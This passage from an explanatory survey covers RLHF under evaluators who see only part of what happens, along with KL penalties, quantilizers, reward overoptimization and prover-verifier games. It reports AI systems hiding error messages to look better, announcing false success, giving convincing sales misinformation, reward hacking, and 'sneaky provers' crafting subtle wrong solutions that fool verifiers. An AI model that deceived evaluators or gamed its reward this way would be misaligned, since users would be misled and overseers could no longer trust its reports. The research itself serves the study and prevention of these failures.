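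Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots, each with 8 billion parameters, on 200 people. Right after the conversation, people were about equally satisfied with both, rating the one trained on immediate verdicts 3.74 out of 5 and the other 3.69. Once they found out whether the product met their requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether they chose to return the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

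The researchers also scored each decision. Buying nothing scored 0, buying an unsuitable product scored −1, and buying a suitable one scored up to 1, depending on its price. People advised by the first chatbot averaged −0.16, so they would have done better on average by buying nothing.

This experiment avoids the main problem with the reading questions, because the chatbot had all the information it needed to be honest and useful. But the training used no human verdicts. The human test also left out the original, untrained chatbot, so the change during training appears only in the simulations.

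Both experiments used models that are small by current standards. A more capable model can earn approval by doing the work well on more tasks, which should weaken the effect on any given task. But its errors can also be more convincing, and people will give it harder work. We can't tell from these experiments which matters more.

### A theory of evaluators who see only part of what happens

The shoppers couldn't see the products' features, and the people judging the robot hand couldn't see depth. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF does when evaluators lack information like this.

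Let G(τ) be the true value of a trajectory τ. The evaluator sees only an observation O(τ), such as a log or a flat video, and has to guess what really happened. B(τ′ | O(τ)) is the probability that the evaluator gives to each possible trajectory τ′ after seeing it. The value that the evaluator assigns is therefore the average

G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | O(τ)) · G(τ′).

A policy's true value, J, is the average of G over everything it does, and its apparent value, J_obs, is the average of G_obs. Lang and colleagues prove that when a given trajectory always produces the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest J_obs, regardless of its J.

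They then split the evaluator's mistakes into overestimation, E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), and underestimation, E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). This gives two ways for training to go wrong, each defined by comparison with the truly best policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the trained policy has a higher average E⁺ and a higher J_obs. It looks better partly because people overestimate it more.
- **Overjustification:** the trained policy has a lower average E⁻ and a lower J. People underestimate it less, but it gives up real value to achieve this.

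If RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly the best, and wouldn't have selected the truly best one, at least one of the two must occur. This is because, for any policy, J_obs − J equals average E⁺ minus average E⁻. Replacing the best policy with the one RLHF selects raises J_obs and lowers J, so the difference between them grows, which requires average E⁺ to rise or average E⁻ to fall.

Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. A policy can show deceptive inflation simply because training selected it for its apparent value.

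### Hiding an error, or proving there was none

In the paper's simplest example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. The driver is worth 1 point and CUDA another 10. If the agent tries to install CUDA and fails, it loses 5 points, or 6 if it hides the error message, because the user would rather know. The evaluator sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either stopped after the driver or tried CUDA, failed and hid the error.

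The table works through two cases. "Suspicion" is the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA.

| After installing the driver, the agent | True value, 50% chance of success | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% chance of success | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
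| tries CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent should try to install CUDA and leave any errors visible. But the evaluator scores a visible failure at −4 and a log that doesn't mention CUDA at −2, halfway between the values for stopping (1) and a hidden failure (−5). Hiding errors therefore raises the policy's apparent value from 3.5 to 4.5 and lowers its true value from 3.5 to 3. RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, an example of deceptive inflation.

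More suspicion would prevent this. With these numbers, hiding errors no longer benefits the agent once suspicion passes five in six. But high suspicion causes a different problem in the second case, where CUDA will probably fail. The agent should stop after installing the driver, yet the evaluator now takes stopping for a hidden failure. RLHF therefore selects a visible attempt at installing CUDA, which fails nine times out of ten, because it shows that the agent hid nothing. This is overjustification, which Lang and colleagues compare to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work in detail and leaves no time to plan the next step.

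The experiments in the paper used simulated evaluators, and the theory assumes that evaluators judge by the average value of the possibilities, which people often don't do. The theory also assumes that evaluators don't know how the policy usually behaves. An evaluator who knew this exactly and reasoned perfectly would judge the policy correctly on average, even without seeing what it did. Training could take evaluators' beliefs into account, though this doesn't always recover the true values.

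Current agents may also make fewer false claims of success when users can check the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined language agents that announce success after failing. In a telecoms test where the simulated user could check the result independently, agents did this in only 3% of failures. The paper treats this link as a hypothesis, and it didn't test whether training for approval had caused the false announcements elsewhere.

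### Errors that look ordinary

Nearly all the errors in these experiments were hard to judge because they looked ordinary, not because they were unfamiliar or unrealistic. The argument about open-access journals looked like a well-sourced answer, the chatbot's claims about televisions sounded like normal sales advice, and the robot hand appeared to be grasping a ball. A log with a hidden failure is identical to the log of an agent that stopped early.

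People tend to reject plainly bizarre behaviour, so training on their judgments may remove it and leave the errors that resemble good work. Strange behaviour is more likely to survive when a reward model scores it highly and no person looks at it.

A method for detecting strange or suspicious behaviour could therefore miss most of these errors. Wen and colleagues tested a method that checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour. In earlier work, it had separated good from bad outputs almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.993) in a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger was present. On the models trained with RLHF, it did little better than guessing.

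The programs are a partial exception because their tangled structure was unusual as well as hard to check. A filter for odd-looking output might have flagged some of them, but it would not have flagged the claim that a television has 8K resolution.

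## Can a policy be kept close to behaviour that people already know?

RLHF usually starts from a reference policy, often a model trained to imitate people, so most of its output resembles things people have already written or done. If the trained policy stayed close to the reference policy, evaluators might encounter much less of the behaviour they misjudge. A KL penalty is the usual way to keep the two policies close.

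### How the KL penalty works

Let π₀ be the reference policy, π the policy in training and r the reward. Training maximizes

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = E[log(π(τ) / π₀(τ))].

Both averages are over the trajectories that π produces. If π produces a trajectory much more often than π₀ would, the logarithm is large, which increases the penalty. The number β is the penalty per nat.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

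π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, a 2022 paper, points out that training with a KL penalty works like Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and one scores a point more. If the penalty's weight, β, is 0.5, the higher-scoring answer becomes about 7 times as likely as the other. If β is 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely.

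If the reference policy never produces a behaviour, the trained policy won't either, however well that behaviour scores. But language models give almost every text some small probability, so in practice the protection depends on how the penalty treats rare behaviour.

### How much a few nats allow

Suppose the reference policy leaves the evaluators' competence region once in 10,000 runs. For a policy to leave it with probability q, the KL divergence must be at least

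q · log(q / 0.0001) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q) / 0.9999).

A policy can reach this minimum by changing only how often it leaves the region and keeping everything else in the same proportions.

| How often the policy leaves the region | Least KL divergence needed | Increase over the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 1,000 | 0.0014 nats | 10 times |
| 1 run in 100 | 0.036 nats | 100 times |
| 1 run in 10 | 0.60 nats | 1,000 times |
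| 1 run in 2 | 3.9 nats | 5,000 times |
| Every run | 9.2 nats | 10,000 times |

A divergence of 3.9 nats is enough to turn a very rare failure into one that happens half the time. Over a 500-token answer, that is less than 0.01 nats per token, which a developer watching the per-token figure could easily overlook.

A small difference in reward can also be enough to cause this change. If everything outside the region scores 9.2β more than everything inside it, the best policy acts outside the region half the time. With β = 0.1, the difference is 0.92 points. In a standard reward model, this means that people would prefer the behaviour outside the region about 72% of the time.

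### Capping the increase

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any action can become than under a reference policy. Jessica Taylor proposed it as an alternative to maximizing a reward that leaves out some of what people care about. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the reference policy's possible actions by reward and picks at random from the top 10%, weighted by how likely the reference policy was to choose them. No action can become more than ten times as likely as before, so a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs under the reference policy would happen at most once in 1,000 runs.

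This quantilizer has a KL divergence of about 2.3 nats from the reference policy. A policy constrained only by a KL limit of the same 2.3 nats could leave the region in up to 32% of runs, about 300 times the quantilizer's worst-case rate.

The cap also limits harm that nobody thought to measure. MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work there, *New paper* (2015), explains that a 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of the reference distribution. If the reference policy causes $1 of unmeasured damage per run on average, the quantilizer causes at most $10 on average. MIRI also warns that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and depend heavily on the choice of reference distribution.

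The cap can be too weak for long tasks if a developer applies it to each decision separately. Suppose a failure takes four unusual actions in a row, each with a 10% chance under the reference policy. If the cap lets each action become ten times as likely, all four can become certain, and the whole sequence becomes 10,000 times as likely. The cap has to cover the entire trajectory to keep the original guarantee.

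Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea on three simple games. In one, the agent was supposed to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards, so an ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned over and fell. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than ordinary agents in all three games. However, only the 0.01-quantilizer in the hopping game clearly beat plain imitation, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Carey also proved that the guarantee disappears if the unmeasured part of the reward can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad.

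### When more optimization made results worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a policy moves away from its starting point. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human evaluators. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with this model and used most of them to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one.

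The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues called this overoptimization. They measured distance as d = √KL and fitted one curve for each method of optimization:

- **Best-of-n sampling**, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score: R(d) = d(α − βd).
- **Reinforcement learning:** R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here β describes the shape of the curve, not the strength of a penalty. For best-of-n sampling, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline. A larger policy did not overoptimize more than a smaller one.

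A KL penalty did not improve this trade-off. The large model's score depended on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty only made the policy stop sooner, much like ending training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be sensitive to their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n sampling for similar results, so the same KL can reflect very different amounts of optimization. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour substantially while adding very little KL.

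Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to score well with an AI judge, using penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking (high scores without good work) at every penalty strength.

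None of these experiments used people to judge the final outputs. They show how a policy exploits the difference between two automatic judges, which is good evidence about reward models but weaker evidence about the limits of human judgment.

### Keeping the agent in familiar situations

The KL penalty for a language model compares the probabilities of its next words. For an agent that acts over many steps, small changes in its actions can add up to a large change in the outcome. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a simulated insulin pump whose reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step, so its actions stayed close to those of the reference policy, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

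Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize changes in the occupancy measure, which is how often the policy visits each situation and takes each action there. They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which grows much faster when a policy does something that the reference policy hardly ever did.

Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. Let r be the correlation between the training reward and the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. With both improvements measured in standard deviations under the reference policy,

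true improvement ≥ (1/r) · (improvement in training reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

Suppose r = 0.8 and training raises the reward it optimises by one standard deviation. If χ² = 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² = 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy could have become worse. In the example where a failure goes from once in 10,000 runs to half of all runs, χ² is about 2,500 if we treat each run as a single choice. The bound then subtracts 30 standard deviations before dividing by r, so a policy that changed that much would have almost no chance of passing.

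The researchers compared the penalties in four simulations where they knew the true reward. Higher numbers are better.

| | Traffic control (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose control (thousands) | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
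| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented disaster in all four simulations but brought almost no improvement in two of them. The χ² penalty did better in all four. These results use the best strength for each penalty, which a developer who didn't know the true reward would have more trouble finding.

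For a chatbot that writes a single answer, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising situations. In that setting, the χ² penalty scored 16.94, the KL penalty 16.81, the reference policy 16.37, and no penalty 9.16. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between penalising actions and penalising situations to matter more for language agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

When the training reward is human approval, r measures how well approval tracks true quality on the reference policy's behaviour. Developers could estimate r by giving evaluators work with known answers. If evaluators are already poor judges of that work, r is low and the theorem allows little movement away from the reference policy.

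### An imitator is not the people it imitates

The reference policy, which we have so far treated as trustworthy, is usually a network trained to predict what trustworthy people would do. Its predictions are uncertain in situations that aren't in its data. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that training can exploit this uncertainty.

Suppose that people would never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1% because its training data has no examples of people refusing to take it. A policy that matches the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people.

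Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result about an idealized imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. For any program that fits the data, there is a slightly longer one that behaves the same way until some new event happens and then pursues reward above all else. Past data cannot distinguish the two programs, so the imitator has to give the second one some weight. A policy can therefore switch to the second program's behaviour while adding only a limited number of nats to its KL divergence from the imitator. More data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and the theory predicts that this happens extremely slowly.

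Real networks are not ideal imitators, so the researchers ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation with Mixtral, which played the student and also served as the reference policy. The agent was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers built a hard limit into the agent so that it could not diverge from the reference policy by more than 10 or 20 nats in a conversation of 256 tokens.

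When allowed a KL divergence of 20 nats from the reference policy, the agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment scorer gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After those, the reference policy also predicted more silence, so continuing added very little. With 10 nats, the agent did the same only some of the time. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations better than the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons, and better than the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

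A budget of 10 nats allows anything that the reference policy would do at least once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent like this. They also found that longer conversations with the same total budget didn't reduce the problem, so they advise developers to watch the total KL divergence rather than the KL divergence per token.

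The silent teacher's behaviour is strange but very easy to judge. The experiment therefore shows that a tight KL limit can fail to keep behaviour familiar. It does not show that such a limit allows errors that people would miss.

### Why developers of reasoning models often drop the penalty

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers often train them on problems whose answers a program can check. The method behind DeepSeek-R1, an influential early example, included a KL penalty. Many later published recipes removed the penalty.

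*DAPO* (2025) argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway, so a penalty for moving away from it is unnecessary. *Magistral* (2025), on models from the company Mistral, adds that keeping a copy of the reference policy in memory uses computing power that the benefit doesn't justify. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls removing the penalty common practice and reports that doing so caused neither overoptimization nor instability. *SWE-Master* (2026) removed the penalty when training its coding agent in order to optimize the reward more aggressively.

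Others have kept the KL penalty for some purposes. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies its strength by subject, and found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trained agents to operate graphical interfaces, using rewards that could only partly verify their actions. Without a KL penalty, the training reward kept rising while performance on the evaluation got worse. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (November 2026) described whether to use the penalty as still contested.

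The pattern makes sense if the penalty is mainly there to stop the policy from exploiting an unreliable reward. A program that checks a numerical answer is harder to exploit than a reward model, so optimizing against it is less risky. But the program checks only the answer, so without the penalty, nothing in the reward favours methods that people would recognize.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses rewards that depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong. As the penalty for departing from the reference policy shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches one that gives only the reference policy's correct answers, in their original proportions. If the reference policy solves a problem by a standard method ten times as often as by an odd one, so does this policy. With no penalty at all, a policy that always uses the odd method scores just as well.

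A small penalty may not be enough to preserve a familiar style, and some models' reasoning has become unreadable after training. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a penalty of 0.001 did not make a stronger model's reasoning any easier for a weaker model to follow. A penalty of 0.1 made the text more predictable to the weaker model but reduced the stronger model's performance by more than five percentage points.

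### What games show about the cost

Games show this drawback more clearly because the final score settles who played better. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that one expert commentator called it very strange and another thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, told *Wired* that, according to the program's model of human play, the chance of a person choosing that move was about one in 10,000.

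A policy that always chooses such a move diverges from human play by 9.2 nats, as in the last row of the first table. A quantilizer with a cap of ten would play the move at most once in 1,000 times. If AlphaGo had been trained on the commentators' first reactions, it would have learned to avoid a winning move.

But unusual moves are not always good. In the fourth game, AlphaGo answered a surprising move from Lee with a mistake and went on to lose. Its developers said it did not detect the problem until several moves later. An expert who had concluded from move 37 that AlphaGo's strange moves were brilliant would have been wrong about this one.

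In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games and beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained a similar network to imitate human experts. It predicted their moves better than the self-taught network did, but played worse.

Chess programs show the same trade-off between playing well and playing like people. In 2020, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues trained nine networks called Maia to predict the moves of amateur players, each on 12 million online games at a particular skill level. The networks predicted about half of people's moves, and up to about 52% at the level they had trained on. Stockfish, an engine much stronger than any human, matched people's moves at most about 40% of the time. The Maia networks do not search ahead, because searching made them less accurate at predicting people. They also copy many human mistakes.

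However, a policy can be stronger than pure imitation without becoming less human-like. In 2022, Jacob, Wu and colleagues introduced piKL, which searches for good moves with a penalty on KL divergence from a model that imitates human play. As in the solution above, the probability of choosing a move is proportional to the imitator's probability for that move multiplied by the exponential of the ratio of the move's estimated value to the penalty strength. In chess and Go, this kind of penalized search played better than imitation alone and predicted people's moves more accurately. A little search can make a model of people more realistic because people think ahead too.

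The researchers then applied piKL to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at the same time and need allies to win. In the version without conversation, piKL predicted human moves as well as the imitator did and was a much stronger player. Later that year, a related group used an extended version of piKL to train two agents called Diplodocus. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, both agents had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third in a rating based on all the results.

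In Diplomacy, an agent benefits from playing like a person, because other players have to anticipate what it will do. Earlier agents that learned only by playing against themselves developed habits that didn't fit well with those of human-like players. In Go, nobody has to cooperate with the program, so being predictable brings no such benefit. How much an agent loses by staying close to human behaviour therefore depends a lot on whether the task involves working with people.

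### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent could also act freely in familiar situations and stop when it reaches an unfamiliar one. Cohen and colleagues recommend an imitator that works this way. It keeps a set of plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives them 60% and 40%. The imitator uses 60% and 30%, and asks a person for help the remaining 10% of the time.

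The imitator can take an action only if every model in the set gives it a nonzero probability. If the set includes an accurate model of the people, any policy within a given number of nats of the imitator is also within that number of nats of the people. Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) introduced the imitator and proves limits on how likely bad events are when it acts. The imitator's requests for help become rare over time.

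Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained networks might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group where mistakes could be catastrophic, since all the networks might fail to account for the same possibility. They also accept that the method could limit how far an agent surpasses people.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025) gives a different algorithm with a similar guarantee. Under its assumptions, the agent's performance approaches that of a human mentor while the rate at which it asks the mentor for help falls towards zero, even though some mistakes are irreversible.

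In practice, an agent has to notice that something is unfamiliar, which can be hard. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested this with agents that had learned the wrong goal in a video game. In training, a coin was always next to the right-hand wall, so an agent could learn to head for the wall and ignore the coin. When the coin moved, every object on the screen was still familiar, and only their arrangement had changed. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations worked less well here than a simple rule of asking for help after spending a long time on a level.

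When no helper is available, the agent can take a cautious action, such as doing nothing. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) told language agents that they could quit a task, and should do so if they couldn't rule out bad consequences. On scales from 0 to 3, safety rose by 0.4 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. But quitting can also cause harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished.

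### Familiar behaviour that people still misjudge

All these methods measure how common or plausible behaviour is under some model of what people do, not whether people can judge it. Human data contain many errors that reviewers miss, so a policy can get worse by producing more of them without doing anything unusual.

Suppose that 3% of the reference policy's answers contain an error that evaluators would miss. A quantilizer with a cap of ten could raise that share to 30%. A policy with a KL penalty could raise it to 50% while diverging from the reference policy by only 1.1 nats. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators approved about 41% of the model's wrong answers to reading questions even before RLHF, so the reference policy already produced many such errors.

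Staying close to human behaviour also excludes good work that people could easily check. For example, hardly anyone would write down the two prime factors of a very large number by chance, so a reference policy gives the right answer a tiny probability. Yet anyone with a computer can check the answer by multiplying the factors.

Developers could improve the reference policy by testing evaluators on its outputs, removing the kinds of work that people often misjudge, and adding unusual work that people judge well. Suppose the new reference policy left the competence region, where evaluators judge reliably, once in 1,000 runs. If a cap prevented training from making any run more than ten times as likely, the trained policy would stay inside the region at least 99% of the time. If evaluators erred at most 5% of the time inside the region, their overall error rate could not exceed 6%, however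 hard the developers optimized within the cap.

This needs estimates of human error across many kinds of behaviour, but tests with known answers can supply them only for errors that somebody knows how to find. An error that every expert overlooks would stay in the reference policy, and the cap would still allow it to become ten times as common.

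## Can a model be trained to produce work that people can check?

Limiting how far training moves a policy doesn't make its work easier to check. Developers could instead reward checkability, which is how well a checker can tell a model's correct work from its incorrect work. Rewarding the solutions that people say convince them is risky, because Wen and colleagues found that training for approval can raise the share of wrong answers that people accept.

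In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model as a checker against a larger model that sometimes tried to fool it. They built on a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. They call a solution legible if it is easy to check, even if it reveals nothing about how the model found the answer.

### How the training works

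The larger model, the prover, writes a solution that ends in an answer. The smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely the solution is to be correct. In the main experiments, the verifier was trained with about a thousandth as much computation as the prover. The problems were grade-school word problems with known answers, and each model trained on a separate half of them.

Each round has three steps:

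1. The researchers collect equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and train the verifier to score the correct ones higher. The formula is almost the same as for a reward model in RLHF, but the labels come from an answer key instead of people.
2. They train the prover by reinforcement learning in two roles, chosen at random. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. The sneaky prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
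3. They add both provers' solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their starting state and begin the next round.

The new verifier therefore learns from the tricks that fooled the last one, and the sneaky prover has to find others.

The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The table shows the reward for a solution that scores 1.5 points above average and for any solution that scores below average.

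| Role and solution | 1.5 points above average | Below average |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, correct | +1.5 | −1 |
| Helpful, incorrect | −1.5 | −1 |
| Sneaky, incorrect | +1.5 | −1 |
| Sneaky, correct | −1.5 | −1 |

With the reward in the table, a helpful prover gains nothing from a correct answer if its solution is less convincing than average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, equal to the verifier's score if the solution suited the prover's role and −2 if it didn't. This worked less well, perhaps because the two provers quickly developed different styles and the verifier could rely on style instead of learning to check the mathematics. Throughout that training, a very small network could easily tell the two provers' solutions apart. With the reward in the table, it could do so by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last.

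### What the game guarantees in theory

Let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, for solution z to problem x. Let c(x, z) be 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it isn't. The helpful prover's solution is h(x) and the sneaky prover's is s(x). Kirchner and colleagues define checkability by two properties:

- **Completeness:** for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier gives it a score of 1.
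- **Soundness:** the verifier gives a score of 0 to every incorrect solution by any prover of the same kind as the helpful one.

Soundness amounts to a false-positive rate of zero, even when the prover is looking for errors that the verifier will miss.

In the idealized game, the verifier's payoff is

−½ E[l(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] − ½ E[l(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x)))],

where l is a penalty that is zero only when the score matches the truth. The prover's payoff is

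½ E[r(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − c(x, s(x)))].

The reward r has to meet two conditions. Any solution that suits the prover's role must earn more than any that doesn't, and among solutions that suit the role, a more convincing one must earn more. The reward in the table breaks the first condition, because a correct but unconvincing solution can earn the helpful prover less than an incorrect one that scores just above average.

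Theorem 1 of the paper concerns a version of the game in which the verifier commits to its scores first and the prover then makes its best response. It states that the players are in equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness both hold. Soundness must hold in equilibrium because, if some incorrect solution could still score above zero, the sneaky prover would switch to it and the verifier would no longer have a perfect record.

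The theorem assumes that the prover can be any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions, and that every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution. The proof also assumes that an error-free verifier is available, which is the difficult part in practice. A small network or a person may be unable to check some solutions at all. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that even the classical theory of interactive proofs models the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly.

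Kirchner and colleagues therefore settle for approximate versions of the two properties. They want the helpful prover to be right on most problems, and the verifier to resist a limited set of attacks. To test resistance, they trained new sneaky provers against each finished verifier and counted how many training steps the provers needed to fool it. The number generally rose with each round. After the first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation withstood every attack for the full 8,000 steps that the researchers tried.

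### What people could check

For comparison, the researchers also trained the prover only to get the right answer. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was correct.

The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from the starting model, from two stages of training for correctness alone, and from the helpful prover after each round. Contractors had 45 seconds for each solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each model and received no feedback on their accuracy. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four people who did no better than chance.

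OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people judged the starting model's solutions fairly reliably. They made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness, and took longer to reach correct verdicts. Their accuracy dropped most on problems the model often got wrong, where checking is most useful.

With the helpful prover, people became more accurate and faster from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the starting model's. Average accuracy in the main comparison ranged from roughly 65% to 85%, so under this time limit even the clearest solutions were outside a competence region that allows 5% errors.

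The contractors had to decide whether the whole solution was valid, but the paper defines correctness by the final answer alone. If the researchers scored the contractors by that definition, they would have counted someone as wrong for rejecting a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

The evidence on the sneaky prover is weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten contractors had one minute per solution. Their accuracy was fairly high but fell over the rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain some of the fall, although practice should have raised their accuracy.

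The sneaky prover's errors became subtler in later rounds. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover worked out Shawna's age correctly and then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The later solution contains no arithmetic mistake, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the error.

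In the same pilot, people judged solutions from a prover that had no roles and was trained only to convince the verifier. The judges' accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds. The pilot was too small and flawed to show that the roles are necessary, but only the main experiment provides good evidence of a benefit to people.

### The price in accuracy

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved 60% of problems, while the model trained only for correctness solved 80%. This loss of about 20 percentage points is the legibility tax. OpenAI says the helpful prover improved half as much as the model trained only for correctness, so the starting model must have solved about 40%.

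Kirchner and colleagues suspect that making work checkable need not reduce accuracy as much as it did in their experiment. Their prover had to use one text both to work out the answer and to justify it. The working that solves a hard problem is often difficult to follow, because it includes failed attempts, changes of notation and skipped steps. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a well-written proof. This would also avoid putting pressure on the first model's chain of thought. They feared that such pressure could lead a model to hide its intentions.

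### Solving first, translating afterwards

Kim and Lee built a system of this kind. They trained a solver only for correct answers and then froze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solution for the verifier.

The translator also has two roles. The faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer and make a convincing case for it. The sneaky translator has to make a convincing case for an incorrect answer, and the researchers give it the correct one so that it knows what to avoid. If a is the solver's solution, T(a) the faithful translation and T′(a) the sneaky one, the translator's payoff is

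½ E[r(v(x, T(a)), f(T(a)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, T′(a)), 1 − c(x, T′(a)))],

where f is 1 if the translation gives the same answer as the solver and 0 otherwise. The only real change from the original game is that f replaces correctness in the first half.

Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness. Under their definition, the verifier must accept the translation whenever its answer is correct, but the answer no longer has to be correct every time. They proved that a translator and verifier are in equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the new completeness and soundness both hold. Like the original theorem, this one assumes that a perfect verifier exists.

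They tested the method on grade-school problems. Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, was both the solver and the translator, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters was the verifier.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

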